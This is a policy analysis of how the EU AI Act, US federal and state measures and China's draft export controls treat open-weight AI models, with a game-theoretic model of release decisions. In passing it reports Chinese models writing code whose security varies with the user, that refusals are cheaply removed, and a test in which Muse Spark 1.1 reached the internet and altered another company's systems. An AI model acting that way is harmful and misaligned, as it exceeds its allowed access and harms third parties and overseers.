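Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5 or have transparency duties under Article 50. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text with the latest changes marked. An open-source program that sorts holiday photographs would be exempt, but one that ranks job applicants would not, because recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. An open-source chatbot would still have to make clear that it is a machine, and an open-source image generator would have to mark its pictures as artificial. Orrick's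 *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exception "surprisingly limited", which seems right because Article 50 covers most of what people call generative AI.

For general-purpose models, the exemption is in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Without it, a developer that puts such a model on the EU market has to:

- write technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, data, computing power and energy use, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
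- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A qualifying open developer does not have to prepare technical documentation, provide information to other companies or appoint a representative, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and must cooperate with regulators. A representative would have had to check the developer's compliance, keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions, so not having to appoint one also removes one of the long-term burdens that open-source groups complained about in 2023.

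Lawmakers explained their reasons in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs of the Act. Recital 102 says that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. It also treats a developer as highly transparent if it publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Under Recital 104, the exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training-data summary, because a developer can publish weights without revealing what data it used or how it respected copyright.

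Promoting innovation could justify an exemption from almost any duty, so the case for exempting developers from these particular duties has to rest on transparency. That case is fairly strong for the information that developers owe to other companies. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish what the model takes in and puts out, what it can and cannot do, and how to build it into a product. Those companies therefore still get most of what they would otherwise receive directly, though they lose details of where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. Because the developer still has to write most of this information, the exemption saves it little work here. It saves more work by removing the duty to prepare technical documentation.

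Many research projects may not need the exemption at all. The Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it covers only models supplied, even for free, in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough minimum size. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission raised this figure after a consultation because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and non-profits. The Commission also treats everything a developer makes from one large training run as a single model, so partly trained copies would not need separate paperwork, as EleutherAI had feared they would.

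### What counts as free and open-source

The July 2025 guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own reading, so a developer that ignores the guidelines takes a risk.

A licence qualifies only if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence: limiting use to research, banning redistribution, requiring an extra licence for companies above a certain number of users, or requiring a separate licence for particular commercial uses. On this reading, the licences for Kimi K3 and Mistral's Devstral 2 fail because of their terms for large companies.

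Safety terms are harder to classify. One paragraph of the guidelines allows no restrictions on use except those that preserve attribution and the sharing terms. A later paragraph lets a developer restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single anyone out. BLOOM's licence, which forbids some uses, might qualify under the later paragraph but not the earlier one. A developer may also check the identity of people who download the model, but the check is unlikely to stop a determined criminal, since the licence must let anyone who passes it give copies to everyone else.

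A developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model. This includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model free, requiring users to buy support, and hosting the model exclusively on a website that charges users or shows them paid advertisements. The Commission usually treats a demand for users' personal data in the same way. A developer may still sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version, as long as the open model works without them. It can therefore keep the exemption while earning money from services around a free model, but not while charging the model's largest users for access.

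For models small enough to qualify, the exemption slightly rewards developers for publishing weights immediately instead of selling access first. Selling access through an interface counts as putting a model on the market, and a model that only its developer hosts, for a fee, does not qualify for the exemption. On a plain reading, a developer that sells access in October and publishes the weights in November, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, owes the full documentation in October, so qualifying in November saves it little work. A developer that publishes the weights on the first day never has to write those documents. Delaying the weights can leave time for safety work, as when Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished its safety evaluations.

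The legal definition also differs from the one that open-source advocates use. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the Act's understanding of "open source" narrow. It is narrower than the one used by companies that call any downloadable model open source, but it requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which includes the training code and detailed information about the data. Qiu and colleagues note that a proposed framework in Singapore went further and asked for everything needed to retrain the model from scratch.

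A developer can therefore qualify for the EU's exemption while telling scientists very little about how it made the model. A stricter definition would make each qualifying release more useful for research, but fewer developers would be willing to meet it. The EU's definition gives most weight to users' freedom, which helps start-ups that want to build on a model more than researchers who want to reproduce one.

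### Models above the compute threshold

The developer of a systemic-risk model must meet all of these duties even if it releases the model under an open licence. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The argument from transparency does not justify an exemption from these further duties, because a regulator cannot tell from a published architecture whether the developer looked for dangerous abilities before release.

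The Act defines systemic-risk models by their "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so the notice may be due before training starts.

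The developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is weak. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't argue that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties.

A developer may have a better argument for keeping its model out of the systemic-risk class if the model trails the frontier. The European Commission expects the level of ability required to count among "the most advanced models" to rise as models improve, so an open model that trails the leaders could fall out of the class while remaining dangerous. The Commission would consider the model's test scores and how far it exceeded the compute threshold, and could still place it in the class by a separate decision.

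A model can also stay below 10²⁵ operations and be very capable. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 30 billion at a time, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training takes

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

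This is about a quarter of the threshold. Distillation opens a wider gap. A developer that trains on another model's answers doesn't have to count the computation that trained the other model. It does have to count the computation that produced the answers, unless they are public. Generating text takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so 100 billion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters add 2 × 10²² operations, or 0.2% of the threshold. The guidelines also accept estimates with a margin of error of 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

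The Commission can deal with such cases by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model. For an open model, though, the designation may come too late to affect copies people have already downloaded. The same limit applies to the Commission's power to ask a developer to recall a model from the market.

People who modify an open model seldom take on duties of their own. The guidelines generally count someone as the developer of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 8 × 10²⁴. Removing the model's refusals takes far less computation, even though it may change the risk more than a large amount of harmless training would. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's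 generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat a small but dangerous modification as a new model, although the person responsible could be hard to find.

### Three invented models

Three companies outside the EU each publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use of one model. The first model, Fern, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Anyone may use it for any purpose. The second, Hazel, has the same size and training as Fern, but a company with more than ten million monthly users has to buy a licence. The third, Oak, has 200 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Its licence also lets anyone use it for any purpose.

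| Duty | Fern | Hazel | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on it | No, beyond what it publishes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, safety tests, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

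Hazel's developer can get Fern's treatment by giving up the licence fee. It could then try to replace the income with optional support contracts.

Oak's developer has no such choice, because changing the licence would not change its duties. If it had trained Oak on 8 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, it would have used 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and had no more duties than Fern's developer, but the model would probably have been weaker. An open developer also has slightly more reason than a closed one to stay below the threshold, because crossing it both brings the safety duties and ends the exemption.

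The cybersecurity duty matters mainly until Oak's developer publishes the weights. After that, only the integrity of the official copy still needs protection.

### The 2026 amendments and the first months of enforcement

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the open-source exemption unchanged. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no relevant changes to the provisions on open systems and models, the compute threshold or the duties of systemic-risk developers. The information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months but rolled back nothing already in force. Developers of free systems for high-risk uses such as recruitment got the same extra time as other developers of high-risk systems.

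The law did add bans that cover some open-source systems. It prohibits supplying AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Article 2(12) does not exempt systems that fall under Article 5, which contains these bans, so they apply even to systems released under a free licence. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse as possible safeguards. If people get around the safeguards, the corrective steps expected of the developer depend partly on how the system was released, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example.

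This is a sensible way to adapt a duty to open release, because developers can take these precautions before release. It also addresses the harm from open models that has the clearest evidence. But the ban applies to systems, so its effect on someone who publishes only the weights of an image model is less certain.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a small open developer with a turnover of €50 million, it would be 30% of annual turnover. Models that were already on the market before August 2025, including many open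 ones, have until August 2027 to comply.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected developers to have already checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU, so it has seen the process first-hand, but it also earns money from the duty to appoint a representative.

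Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had since questioned two leading closed companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents. A month earlier, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

These first steps give little indication of how the Commission will treat a developer that wrongly claims the exemption. Such a case may arise from a complaint sooner than from an inspection. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report a developer that has broken the rules. For example, a company that wanted documentation for Hazel could complain that the developer had called the model open-source and refused to provide the documentation.

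### A mathematical model of the release decision

Qiu and colleagues analyse how a rule like this one affects a developer that can choose how open to be. The developer starts with a model whose base performance is α₀ and chooses an openness ω between 0 and 1, where 1 means everything is public and free to use. A specialist company, such as a maker of legal software, then fine-tunes the model to a higher performance α₁. For simplicity, α₁ is also the revenue from the finished product. If ω is below the legal threshold θ, the developer pays a penalty p, which in the EU's case is the cost of the duties that a qualifying developer can skip.

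The two companies bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue if the model is closed. As the model becomes more open, the developer can charge for less of it, so its share falls to δ(1 − ω). The specialist's profit is

(1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − *c*ωα₁

The first term is the specialist's share of the revenue. The second is the cost of fine-tuning, which rises steeply with the size of the improvement and falls as the model becomes more open. The third is the specialist's share of the cost of running the model, where *c* is the running cost per unit of performance.

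The specialist improves the model until a little more performance would cost as much as it earned. At that point,

1 − δ(1 − ω) = 2(α₁ − α₀)/ω + *c*ω

Solving for α₁ gives

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − *c*ω)/2

With α₀ = 1, δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the specialist raises performance to 1.45 if the model is fully open, 1.175 if ω is 0.5 and about 1.03 if ω is 0.1. Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist and lets it keep more of the revenue.

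The developer's profit is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − *c*(1 − ω)α₁ − *p* (only if ω is below θ)

Here ε is the reputation the developer gains from openness, and α₀ω is the cost of documenting the model and releasing it safely. Suppose ε is 0.15 and δ stays at 0.5. A developer that keeps the model almost fully closed earns 0.4 minus the penalty. The table shows what happens if it opens the model just enough to meet the threshold.

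| Threshold θ | Fine-tuned performance | Developer's profit if it meets the threshold | Penalty above which it opens the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.285 | 0.115 |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 0.055 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 1.175 | −0.177 | None |

A moderate penalty is enough to make the developer meet the lowest threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the penalty has to consume most of the developer's profit. At 0.5, no penalty works, because meeting the threshold would lose money. The developer stays closed and pays the penalty if it is below 0.4, and releases nothing if it is higher, so raising the penalty further would not produce more openness.

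These figures hold δ fixed, but in the paper the companies renegotiate it when the rules change. This can make openness more attractive, especially for weak models. In one example, α₀ is 0.1, and the developer keeps the model closed without regulation. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, it opens the model to 0.6 and negotiates a larger share of what it can still charge for. Fine-tuned performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27, the developer's profit from 0.0478 to 0.0575, and the specialist's profit from 0.048 to 0.109. Both companies gain because the weak model was worth little without the specialist's improvements.

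For a stronger model, with α₀ at 1, Qiu and colleagues find that a higher threshold can still increase openness and fine-tuning up to a point, but the specialist gains at the developer's expense. Once the model is strong enough for the developer to stay closed and pay the penalty, raising the threshold further only adds to the regulator's work. If the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws, as in the 0.5 row of the table.

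The paper also gives a formula for the penalty at which staying closed and just meeting the threshold are equally profitable:

*p* = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − *c*)α₁

The formula is unreliable because it assumes that the model performs equally well after fine-tuning whether it is open or closed, although a specialist can hardly improve a closed model in this game. For the weak model above, the formula gives a break-even penalty of about 0.195, but in the paper's own solution the developer opens the model at a penalty of 0.05. If the closed model gets no fine-tuning and δ is 0.97, the share in that solution, the break-even penalty is about 0.035. The direct comparisons of profit are therefore a better guide.

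The results depend on several assumptions. The game assumes that fine-tuning becomes enormously expensive as ω approaches zero, but some closed developers let customers fine-tune models through an interface. The game therefore probably exaggerates what openness adds for light fine-tuning. It also starts after the developer has trained the model, so it cannot show whether a rule discourages companies from training one. It includes no competing developers, although a rival's open release might push a company to open its own model whatever the penalty. Finally, it assumes that better performance is always good and that nobody misuses the model.

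Treating openness as a single number matters most for the EU, because the Act exempts only developers that meet every condition on a list. A company that published its weights, code and data but charged its largest users would fail, while one that published only its weights and some basic information under a free licence would pass. The first company would score higher on most scales of openness.

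### Whether the saving can change what developers release

In these examples, a developer releases its weights only when the penalty for staying closed is large compared with its profit. The weak model's developer did so when the penalty was slightly more than its entire profit. Even at the lowest threshold, the stronger model's developer needed a penalty equal to 29% of its profit. For a company such as Moonshot or Mistral, the cost of writing two sets of documents and hiring a representative is unlikely to come close to that share.

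The exemption is more likely to change a developer's licence than its decision to publish weights. Hazel's developer has already decided to publish. If its large users pay €2 million a year in licence fees and the extra duties cost €200,000, it will keep charging them. If the fees bring in only €50,000, it should drop the fee and claim the exemption. Hosts and start-ups would benefit from the freer licence, but researchers and most ordinary users could download Hazel either way.

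Moonshot's behaviour fits this reasoning. In July 2025 the Commission said that requiring large users to get an extra licence disqualifies a model from the exemption, and a year later Moonshot published K3 with a similar clause. This is weak evidence, because K3 is so large that it may be above the compute threshold, in which case it couldn't have qualified under any licence. Moonshot may also have paid little attention to European law. But the company didn't find the exemption attractive enough to give up the clause.

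A foreign developer can also avoid the duties by clearly prohibiting the distribution and use of its model in the EU. A European company that built the model into a product anyway would then take on the developer's duties. For a small foreign laboratory with few European customers, excluding the EU might be cheaper than hiring a representative. The cost of a representative is roughly fixed, so it is a far greater burden for a start-up with five employees than for Alibaba. The exemption gives such small laboratories a reason to allow European use instead, which is probably its largest contribution to the spread of open models.

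The rule may also influence companies that save little from it. Qiu and colleagues point out that a legal threshold can become a target, and that companies may try to meet it because they expect competitors to do so. If European customers began to ask for models that met the Act's definition, a developer might drop a commercial restriction from its licence to win their business. The developer would be responding to the definition more than to the saving, and a voluntary label could have much the same effect.

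The exemption probably has close to no effect on the frontier. The strongest models generally take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so their developers cannot claim the exemption, and anyone may publish a research method without it. Lawmakers could create a stronger incentive by excusing open developers from more expensive duties. But the Act's most demanding duties for general-purpose models are the safety duties for the most capable ones, where a mistaken release could do the most harm.

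## Exemptions for open models in the United States and China

The EU's exemption for open models does not cover the most capable ones. In August 2026 the White House created a safety review for the most capable models but left open ones out. The review is voluntary and its text is secret. Even so, this exclusion could matter more than the EU's exemption, because it applies to testing before release rather than to paperwork. The main argument for excluding open models is competition with China.

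### If the world builds on Chinese models

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, a larger share than American models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model, so they will adapt an open one to their own languages and laws. The country that supplies these open models will earn much of the money and influence technical standards. On this view, limits on American open releases would not slow China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

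The security flaws of Chinese models strengthen the case, because anyone who builds on these models inherits the flaws. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to trick or hijack than American ones, and adds that several Chinese models write code that is more or less secure depending on who the user is.

The argument also assumes that legal duties would noticeably reduce American open releases. But American developers fell behind in open models while they had almost no such duties. The Manhattan Institute instead blames American companies' irregular open releases, which customers can't plan around, and the leading laboratories' decision to keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. A month of testing might still deter a start-up racing a Chinese release, but exempting it from testing would not fix the problems that put it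 behind.

Open release also makes rivals more capable. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models into an intelligence tool, although Meta's licence banned military use. How much a rival gains depends on what it already has. An American open model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro gives China very little. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, Chinese developers would gain months of progress at once, and Anthropic could not stop them from distilling the model by closing their accounts.

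The competition argument is therefore strongest for American models that only match what China already gives away, and these need the least scrutiny. It is weaker for much more capable models. Testing those would have a real drawback, since it would take a clearly better American model to win users back, but releasing them would also help rivals and criminals most.

### American policy up to 2025

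Before 2026, the United States mostly did not restrict open weights. In July 2024 NTIA advised the federal government to monitor the risks instead of restricting publication. It recommended that officials gather evidence about both open and closed models from developers, hosting platforms and auditors, so that they could respond quickly if the risks changed.

California came closest to a binding rule with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down, and supporters of open weights objected that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators then limited this duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause mass harm.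 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a rule based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but excluded published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left most open development outside the controls. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, called for government support for open models because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release.

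### The June order and Kimi K3

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. On a plain reading, the review would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. The order does not mention open weights, and it rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

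Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the review voluntary in name only. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a wide launch in July.

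Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that month. The model came close to the American leaders on general tests, and the Chinese company had no reason to submit it to an American review. Officials were also accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes several measures that the administration had considered against Chinese models:

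- adding developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations with which Americans need a licence to do certain business;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach;
- having the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director advise against using the models.

The hosting rule would probably affect businesses most. Most K3 customers rent the model, and few hosts would accept unlimited liability for something they didn't build. An advisory would leave companies free to choose, although banks and government contractors might treat it as an order.

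The industry letter of July 24 was part of a wider campaign against such measures. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association led the campaign. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries in late July, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. MacCarthy believes the campaign "overshot its mark", because it was meant to prevent a ban on open models but seems to have also helped win them an exemption from safety review.

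### What is known of the August framework

On August 4 White House staff briefed about a dozen AI companies on the framework that the June order required. The White House does not plan to publish it, so outsiders know about it through leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are public.

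During the review, the model spends 30 days in a high-security environment, where employees have limited access to it and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release.

Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, expected the framework to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and described the exemption as one for open models made by American companies. SmarterX, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese open models appear to be exempt too. The difference hardly matters, because the review is voluntary and Chinese companies would be unlikely to join.

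The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. The first is that a government check of an open model's safeguards would be of little use, because anyone can strip them out. The second is that the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said he wants the whole world to prefer American open-source AI.

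The point about safeguards is a poor reason to skip this particular review, which is about how well a model can hack. That ability matters more if users can remove the safeguards. The competition argument is better, but it only works if the review deters developers from publishing, and a free, voluntary 30-day review seems unlikely to deter many.

MacCarthy's best example against the exemption is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in requiring less testing of it for that reason. The example shows what is wrong with the exemption in principle, though the exemption may have made no difference to Meta. According to Ramkumar, Meta might not have had to submit its closed models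 either, because they were less capable than the leading companies' models.

The exemption also lets a developer near the threshold avoid the review by promising to publish its weights. Staged releases are harder to classify. If an American company sold access to a powerful model a month before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, the reported definition would leave unclear whether the model was "closed" during that month.

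NTIA's point that closed models show what open ones will later be able to do is a better reason for testing only closed models. The government can also test an open model without permission as soon as its weights are public, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but by then the test can only help defenders prepare.

### Whether a leap in capability ends the exemption

Xinhua, summarising American reports, wrote that open models exempt at first might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability. Mitchell's sources said that officials were considering adding open models to the framework. Neither report describes an automatic trigger. If the framework covers only closed models, no open model qualifies, however capable, until officials change the definition.

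The definition was still unsettled in September. A source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Open models have since made the kind of leap officials might have had in mind. By December AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June in simulated attacks. But K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so ending the exemption would not have brought it into the review. The best American open models, such as Amazon's Ergo, are weaker. So far the exemption has probably not let any dangerous American model go untested, but it will start to matter if American open developers catch up, as the administration hopes.

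The secrecy of the White House's AI review framework makes it hard for developers of open models to plan. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview, and that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right have asked it to publish the text. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also unknown. A start-up that wants to train a powerful open model therefore can't read the terms of its exemption or find out how powerful the model could be before officials would review it.

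### State laws and bills in Congress

State law makes no exception for open weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law treats letting others modify or copy a model as deploying it, so developers who publish weights have the same duties as those who sell access.

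New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have been hardest on open developers, because they can't reduce the risk after publication. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

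Both laws use a compute threshold so high that it excludes many open models anyway. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 100 × 10⁹) ≈ 170 trillion tokens

This is more than ten times the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. The revenue condition spares smaller companies the heavier duties, whether their models are open or closed. Neither state requires a developer to pass a government test before release, so even a covered open developer mainly has to disclose what it did.

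Members of Congress have proposed both restricting and promoting open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes bipartisan proposals that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release and could make it a crime to upload or download others. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

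The broadest House proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its rules on frontier models as the most important part for many AI companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft defines large frontier developers, independent verification organisations and material modifications. The last definition could matter a good deal for open models, because it may determine when someone who fine-tunes published weights takes on a developer's duties.

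Senate negotiators have discussed a tougher bill but had published no text by mid-September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities and override state AI laws.

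Together, those two provisions could exempt open models without mentioning them. If Congress defined the most advanced models as those that match the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the federal duties would not apply to an open model a few months behind. If Congress had also overridden SB 53, the model's developer would have no duties under that California law either. Defining the most advanced models by a fixed level of capability would avoid this.

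The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override whenever an administration uses that power, including against open weights. At the end of November, Congress had not passed a law setting safety duties for frontier models, and Amodei was still outlining what a federal law should contain.

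### China's draft export controls

China has regulated AI mainly through the services people use. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China, not to those that only develop the technology. Moonshot's chatbot therefore has to meet the rules, but posting weights for others to use does not clearly count as offering a service.

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it aimed partly to prevent misuse.

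The exemption covers models that are already public, so the draft would not stop a foreign company from using Kimi K3. Moonshot's next Kimi model would not be exempt before its release, so if it contained a listed technology, Moonshot might need a licence, though a simplified one, to publish it for the first time. Beijing could then stop an open release before anyone could copy the weights, which the White House framework does not let Washington do. However, the reported terms do not require a safety test, and officials could refuse a licence just to keep a commercial advantage at home.

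The draft would also restrict some closed models less than open ones. It covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. A Chinese company with a listed model could therefore sell access to it worldwide without a licence, but might need one to publish the weights. If licences were slow or uncertain, the company would have a reason to keep the model closed.

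This weakens the American argument from national competition, which depends on a steady supply of Chinese open models. If Beijing held back the best ones, American developers could win users without any exemption. So far it has not obviously done so. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

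### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade to get more American open models. Leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, such as theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

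The laboratories have reason to want the protection, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and some safety agreements look like the ones it forbids. If two companies agree to stop training until they have solved a safety problem, they are also agreeing to limit output. Felstead (2025), in a paper on American antitrust policy and AI safety, lists this among the legal risks, along with dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and Lawfare suggests that they may have done so for fear of regulators.

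Whether the scheduled releases would compete with Chinese models depends on how old the released models are. Epoch's average gap between open models and the frontier equals about seven months of progress. A closed American model published a year after launch would therefore be weaker than the best open model. It would have to be published within about seven months of launch to match it.

A schedule that fast would soon cover models with serious hacking skills. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so its weights would have been due for release in November. An evaluator who considered only the model's abilities would probably have blocked the release. One who considered only the risk the release added might have allowed it, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was available by then and was about as good at hacking as a later Mythos model. The trade therefore needs a clear rule about marginal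 risk so that the laboratories know what they have promised to publish.

Under this trade, a company that would rather keep its model closed also has little reason to make it safe enough to publish, because failing the evaluation would free it from its promise to do so. The evaluators would therefore need to check that the developer had made a reasonable effort at safety, for example by filtering biology data before training.

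Giving companies legal protection for joint work only if they open their models could also lose some of the safety benefit. If joint testing reduces the chance of a disaster, the public gains whether or not the companies open their models. A laboratory that refused to do so would lose the protection and might stop cooperating. Congress could avoid this by protecting joint safety work unconditionally and limiting the condition to joint action against distillation, which has more obvious commercial value.

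The proposal would still give American companies more reason than a plain exemption to publish strong models that they now keep closed, and the risk evaluation would come before each release. An exemption from a voluntary 30-day review gives OpenAI or Anthropic almost no reason to publish weights worth billions of dollars.

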